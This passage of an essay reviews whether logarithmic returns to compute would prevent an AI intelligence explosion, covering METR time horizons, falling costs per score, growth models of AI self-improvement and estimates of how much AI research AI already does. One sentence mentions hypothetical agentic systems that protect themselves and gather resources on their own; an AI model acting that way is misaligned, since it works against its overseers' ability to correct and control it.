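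METR updated its measurements in November 2026, adding longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on work that required judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics.

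These horizons don't apply to all intellectual work. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that most of its tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and that the human times are for a capable person new to the project. Like Constantin's graphs, the trend tracks progress over time, so it mixes the effects of extra compute and better methods.

### The falling cost of a given score

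Cost figures separate the two a little better. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), written for Epoch AI, reports that the cost of reaching a given score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The full study, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), covers five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill since 2023.

In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for about 0.04 cents a question. This 750-fold drop in price was much faster than average, since the average rate would have produced a drop of less than 50-fold over the same period.

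By the same estimates, the cost of a given score has fallen six times as fast as the cost of compute. Cheaper hardware can explain only part of the fall, and most of the rest presumably comes from better training and smaller models that match older, larger ones. This is compatible with diminishing returns, because the next few points may cost ten times as much as the last few at any one time, even if better methods make both much cheaper a year later. Constantin allowed for this in January 2017 when she wrote that doing better than the hardware trend would take new algorithms.

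### Concepts and breakthroughs

The record is harder on her doubt that a network would learn to handle general statements before people understood how concepts work.

Mathematical proof is a good test of this. The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, requires written proofs, which often have to hold for every whole number or every triangle. *AI in 2025* reports that unreleased reasoning models succeeded at the 2025 contest within the human time limit, and that OpenAI's was supposedly just a language model with extra reinforcement learning. The essay also notes that language models helped with research mathematics in many cases that year, though people usually steered them a good deal and the results followed from known facts and techniques.

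If OpenAI did build its model that way, the model could reason about every triangle without anyone first programming an account of concepts into it, and its success counts heavily against that part of Constantin's argument. Contest proofs are a less direct test of her example of the concept "man", which has to still apply when the camera changes, because a man, unlike a triangle, has no exact mathematical definition.

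She had also predicted that strong AI would need a conceptual breakthrough. Whether that prediction has held depends on what counts as a breakthrough. The main architecture behind language models is the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in June 2017, four months after her post. It lets a model weigh every part of a text against every other part. Constantin had classed new architectures such as LSTMs and convolutional networks as minor advances, so by her standard the transformer is minor too. Reinforcement learning was already established when she wrote, and she dated Q-learning to 1989, but developers have since found a powerful new use for it in training language models to reason.

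Her narrower prediction, that strong AI was very unlikely without at least minor advances, therefore still stands. Her broader prediction has held up less well. No advance since 2017 is obviously on the level of neural networks or backpropagation, yet systems built from a minor advance, an old training method and a lot of compute now solve Olympiad problems and help with original mathematics. Someone who counts the transformer as a conceptual breakthrough could still defend her, but only by ranking it higher than she ranked the architectures it most resembles.

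### What she withdrew and what she kept

Constantin still held a version of her 2017 argument in April 2023, when she published *Why I Am Not An AI Doomer*. She argued that an AI able to pursue goals in the world would need a model of that world, an understanding of cause and effect, and goals that keep their meaning when its way of representing the world changes. The last condition is her earlier two-camera problem applied to goals. She didn't think language models or the other main lines of research were on course to meet these conditions, and she expected the necessary ideas to come from a few people outside the mainstream.

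In *Rethinking AI*, which appears to date from around the start of June 2024, Constantin withdrew the 2017 post's main argument. She had doubted that machine learning was on track to acquire whatever makes human intelligence special, but now wrote, "I no longer believe that." She thought the industry would probably create minds as fully intelligent as human ones eventually.

The reasons she gave had little to do with returns to compute. She had assumed that AI-trained robots made no commercial sense, but then the robotics company Figure AI raised $675 million. She had also expected unorthodox researchers to struggle to find money, but they were finding it. She wrote that people might be lazy and cliquish, but with so much money at stake, competition would favour whoever built the most capable systems. In her view, if a method was lucrative enough, it would not stay too hard, too expensive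 or too strange for ever.

Constantin kept more of her 2017 position than it first appears. She still wrote of researchers taking AI beyond what "blind" scaling could offer, which suggests she still saw a need for new ideas. The biggest change was in her confidence that somebody would have those ideas and get the money to try them.

She also remained doubtful about agency, the pursuit of goals. She thought it might require some awareness of one's own existence, and that no AI of the time had it. METR's long software tasks do not settle this, because people set the goals in those tasks, while Constantin was thinking of systems that would protect themselves and gather resources on their own.

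Her firmest remaining claim was that mastering the physical world requires interacting with it. She didn't believe that papers, manuals and diagrams hold enough information for an AI to invent things that work at the first attempt, so she thought a language model trained only on existing digital data would not invent molecular nanotechnology. She also made a testable prediction, which her 2017 argument about concepts had lacked: however good AlphaFold (DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes) became, no drug would enter clinical trials without some laboratory experiment outside a living body before the animal tests.

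## Would logarithmic returns prevent an intelligence explosion?

The argument that logarithmic returns would prevent an intelligence explosion has two premises. The first is that AI ability grows with the logarithm of its inputs, so each equal gain takes a doubling of resources. The second is that when AI improves itself, its own ability is the input. If both hold, each round of self-improvement achieves less than the one before, relative to what has gone into it, and growth fizzles out. Others made this argument from evidence like Constantin's, both before and after her post.

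*The Curve of Capability*, an early LessWrong post, treats the first premise as a general law. Its author added half a megabyte of memory to an Amiga in the late 1980s and 2,048 megabytes to a Dell many years later, and found the two upgrades about equally useful, since each doubled the machine's memory. The post finds the same pattern in chess and Go ratings, rocketry, the time it takes to write a program and the brain sizes of animals. Human evolution looks like an exception, because our ancestors' brains only tripled in size while they went from a small niche to mastery of the world. The author argues that apes already had superb perception and movement and lacked only symbolic thought. AI could make a similar leap only if researchers had long neglected some essential ability, and the author saw no sign of that.

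One commenter objected that the law of logarithmic returns covers extra hardware but not better algorithms. The commenter's example was RSA-129, a 129-digit number that cryptographers published in 1977 as a factoring challenge. The commenter recalled estimates that factoring it would take hundreds of years, even with Moore's law. Much faster methods let researchers do it in 1994. The post's account of chip design also fits poorly with the idea that growth would slow down. It says that each generation of chips takes twice the computing power to design, and that the previous generation supplies it. If so, computing power keeps doubling at regular intervals, which is exponential growth.

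Ed Felten gave the argument a mathematical form in January 2018, in the post on Princeton CITP's blog that contained his chess graph. The mathematician I. J. Good had written in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any human could design still better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Felten asked what would happen if designing machines were like playing chess, where exponential growth in inputs had produced only a straight line in Elo. Suppose that intelligence, I, grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm:

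dI/dt = k log I

The logarithm changes so slowly that it is almost constant, so after a long time T, intelligence has risen to roughly T log I. By then log I is close to log T, so I is about T log T, which grows barely faster than a straight line. If k is 1, time is in years and I starts at 2, intelligence reaches about 500 after a century and 7,800 after a thousand years. Felten found it very plausible that machine design has returns like these, but said nobody could know for sure. He concluded that those who expect an explosion have the burden of proof.

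### Adding and multiplying

Felten's result also depends on his assumption that a designer of a given ability adds the same number of points to intelligence each year, however high intelligence already is. If such a designer instead raised intelligence by a fixed percentage each year, the equation would become dI/dt = k I log I. From the same starting point, I would pass 6 after one year, 160 after two and a million after three, while Felten's version takes three years to get near 6. The returns are equally logarithmic in both equations, because each treats a designer's ability as the logarithm of intelligence.

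Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, thinks this second equation could plausibly arise. If I is the number of AI researchers, and each contributes in proportion to the logarithm of that number because they learn a little from one another, their total contribution is proportional to I log I. He adds that slightly stronger diminishing returns would prevent this kind of growth.

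Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, asked in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) what returns an AI would get from using its thinking to improve itself. Graphs of chess ratings against compute show how much ability an AI gets from a given amount of hardware, but not how much further it could improve itself with that ability.

In software, improvements often multiply. A training method that halves the compute needed for a given result does so whether the developer owns a hundred chips or a hundred thousand, and the next improvement applies on top of it. Ord's main example uses this fact. It adapts a 1995 model of economic growth by the economist Charles Jones, with these symbols:

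- A is efficiency, the amount of research an AI system does per unit of compute.
- C is the compute available for running AI researchers, so the total research labour is C × A.
- λ (lambda), which is at most 1, measures how well research divides among many workers. At 1, twice the workers make twice the progress. Lower values mean that they duplicate one another's work.
- β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find as efficiency rises.
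- δ (delta) is a constant for the productivity of each researcher.

Efficiency then grows as

dA/dt = δ (CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing by A gives the proportional growth rate, δ C^λ A^(λ−β). With compute fixed, this rate rises as A grows if λ is greater than β and falls if λ is smaller. If λ is 0.8, for example, each doubling of efficiency takes 19% less time than the last when β is 0.5, and 15% more when β is 1.

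The individual systems need not become any cleverer in this model. They start out as good at AI research as people, and a hundredfold gain in efficiency lets the same chips run a hundred times as many of them, so a logarithmic link between compute and ability doesn't stop the process. Ord calls this an "efficiency explosion" and regards it as a lower bound, since the systems could also work on raising their own intelligence. But the outcome could still be fairly modest. If ability rises by one step per doubling of efficiency, a millionfold gain in efficiency makes each system only 20 steps better.

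Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate the same mechanism with small numbers in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In their example, one AI writes one research paper a month. Two papers are enough to double efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two AIs, and the process repeats. The table compares what happens when each doubling takes 3 times as many papers as the last and when it takes 1.5 times as many.

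| Doubling of efficiency | AIs at work | Papers needed (threefold rise) | Months | Papers needed (1.5-fold rise) | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

Both cases have diminishing returns because research gets harder in each. In the first, progress slows because difficulty more than doubles each time the workforce doubles. In the second, progress accelerates, and if nothing interfered, efficiency would grow without limit before the end of the eighth month.

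Papers on this subject define r differently. Ord's r is the exponent 1+λ−β, while Forethought and several others use r for the ratio λ/β. Both exceed 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, but a λ of 0.8 and a β of 0.5 give 1.3 on Ord's definition and 1.6 on the other. The ratio is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. It is the more common measure of research returns, and the estimates below all use it or something close to it.

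Progress can be fast even while it is slowing down. Eth and Davidson suppose that the first doubling of efficiency after full automation takes a month. With research returns of 0.7, each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, but efficiency still rises about thirtyfold within a year. With returns of 3, the next three doublings take 19 days, 12 days and just under 8 days.

### Small advantages

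The writer Gwern Branwen raises a different objection to the argument in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, which responds in part to the technologist Ramez Naam. Naam argued that if the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as its makers could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. Branwen answers that the AI could copy itself without any loss of intelligence. Naam's calculation also holds resources fixed, but a capable AI could acquire more computers.

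Branwen's larger objection is that small gains in ability can have large consequences. Magnus Carlsen's peak chess rating was about 2882, and the program Komodo had a rating of 3358 in 2016. Under the Elo formula, Komodo would take about 94% of the points in single games and have a 99.8% chance of winning a five-game match. Similarly, humans have remade the planet with 86 billion neurons each, about 113 times as many as a cat, even though each extra neuron presumably added less ability than the one before.

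These examples show that AI could become very powerful despite diminishing returns, but not that it would do so quickly. Komodo was almost certain to beat Carlsen, but this did nothing to speed up work on the next version of Komodo. Branwen's reply is therefore strong against anyone who infers that superhuman AI would hardly matter, but much weaker against Felten, whose claim was about the rate of growth.

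### Measuring research returns

Whether λ exceeds β is an empirical question, which Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) tried to answer in *Estimating Idea Production* for chess and vision, two of the fields Constantin used. For chess, they studied the program Stockfish's progress from 2013 to 2024. They first converted its Elo gains into efficiency gains, using the Stockfish project's rule that about 99 points are worth a doubling of computing speed. On that scale, the straight line that Felten took as a sign of weak returns becomes exponential growth.

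Erdil and colleagues measured research effort by the number of tests the project ran each day on proposed changes to the program. They estimated research returns at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. That points to a fizzle, though the estimate is only slightly more than one standard error below the threshold of 1. The estimate also depends heavily on the method. Dividing the yearly growth of efficiency (55%) by the yearly growth of testing (23%) gives about 2.4, well above the threshold. They prefer the lower figure because the division assumes steady growth, which Stockfish did not have.

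For vision they estimated 1.44, with a 90% interval from 0.82 to 2.42. This estimate is less certain than the one for chess because it relies on a single average rate of progress, a doubling of efficiency every nine months from 2012 to 2022, and on a count of people publishing in the field. Erdil and colleagues warn that such results are of little value if the underlying model is wrong. Humans did the research in both fields, so the estimates show how quickly ideas ran out for human researchers, while an explosion also requires AI to do the research.

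Forethought's best guess for AI software as a whole was 1 to 4. Eth and Davidson raised their figure above most of the direct estimates because efficiency measures miss new abilities and some of the gains from post-training. They then cut the range to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for fixed hardware, because researchers in the past had more compute for experiments every year, and each increase in scale may have made new, easy improvements possible. Both adjustments are judgement calls, and the second puts the threshold well inside the range.

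### Bottlenecks

However many AI researchers there are, they need chips to test their ideas. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how far research labour can replace compute, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above 1, labour can readily replace compute. If it is below 1, each is of limited use without the other, and a growing number of AI researchers would eventually be waiting for experimental results. In that case, an explosion would require ideas to become easier to find as AI improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

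They looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and chips between 2014 and 2024, as compute became cheaper relative to wages. The elasticity of substitution was 2.58 when they counted raw compute, and −0.10 when they counted experiments near the size of the largest models. A negative elasticity is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The estimates differ because a unit of compute became much cheaper, while an experiment at the largest scale became more expensive.

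The data are too limited to show which is right, with only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute, which makes the number of large experiments constant. Much depends on whether researchers can learn from small experiments. Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. If AI researchers could do this routinely, fixed hardware would hold them back much less.

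Another bottleneck is the work that AI can't do at all. In Ord's model, enough copies of a system can make up for any weakness in it. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible, since it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. This is a good objection, and it partly restores the case that logarithmic returns would prevent an intelligence explosion. If each system's ability rises slowly, people may still have to do the hardest tasks, and running more copies won't help.

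Tadepalli's model therefore has two conditions. Efficiency must rise fast enough to keep enlarging the AI workforce, and AI must take over research tasks fast enough that the remaining human work doesn't hold up the rest. Each condition holds if its returns exceed 1. Tadepalli estimated efficiency returns at 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. For capability, he used METR's time horizons and the range of task lengths in its tests to calculate that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. That gave capability returns of 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

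Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations that varied the uncertain inputs. Tadepalli says this is not the probability of an explosion, because the simulations sample only from ranges chosen to span the published evidence. He is more confident that efficiency is the weaker link, as it was in 80% of the simulations. The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training, so it does not address the shortage Whitfill and Wu investigated.

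Even without either bottleneck, each improvement takes time to put into effect. Training a large model, for example, can take months. Ord proves that, however much each round of improvement achieves, growth cannot reach infinity by a fixed date unless the time per round shrinks towards zero. He thinks this time probably has a minimum. If so, progress might accelerate while AI shortens each round, then settle into exponential growth much faster than today's, and finally level off.

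### How much AI research AI does

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimated how close current AI systems are to self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress speeds up without more human labour or compute. Their calculation builds in logarithmic returns. Ability on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index rises by about 4.5 points whenever training compute doubles, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. They also estimate that algorithmic efficiency has recently grown about as fast as research effort. Progress therefore sustains its own acceleration if a 4.5-point gain in ability more than doubles research effort, a threshold of about 15% per point.

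In a survey, engineers at Anthropic reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. That is a compounded gain of 9% for each of the 16 points that Claude models had gained since February 2025. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, so the true gain per point is probably even further below the threshold. They also think the gain per point is rising, because recent improvements in ability have helped researchers far more than early ones did. For example, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

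In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic gave a more direct estimate, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised that work, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The effect on overall speed could still be small. If the other 74% took as long as before and could not be skipped, research would go only about 35% faster even if Claude did its part instantly.

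Leading a piece of work is also easier than inventing a method that raises efficiency, and the growth models require such inventions. Epoch AI tested this ability in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) by asking AI models to devise a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.
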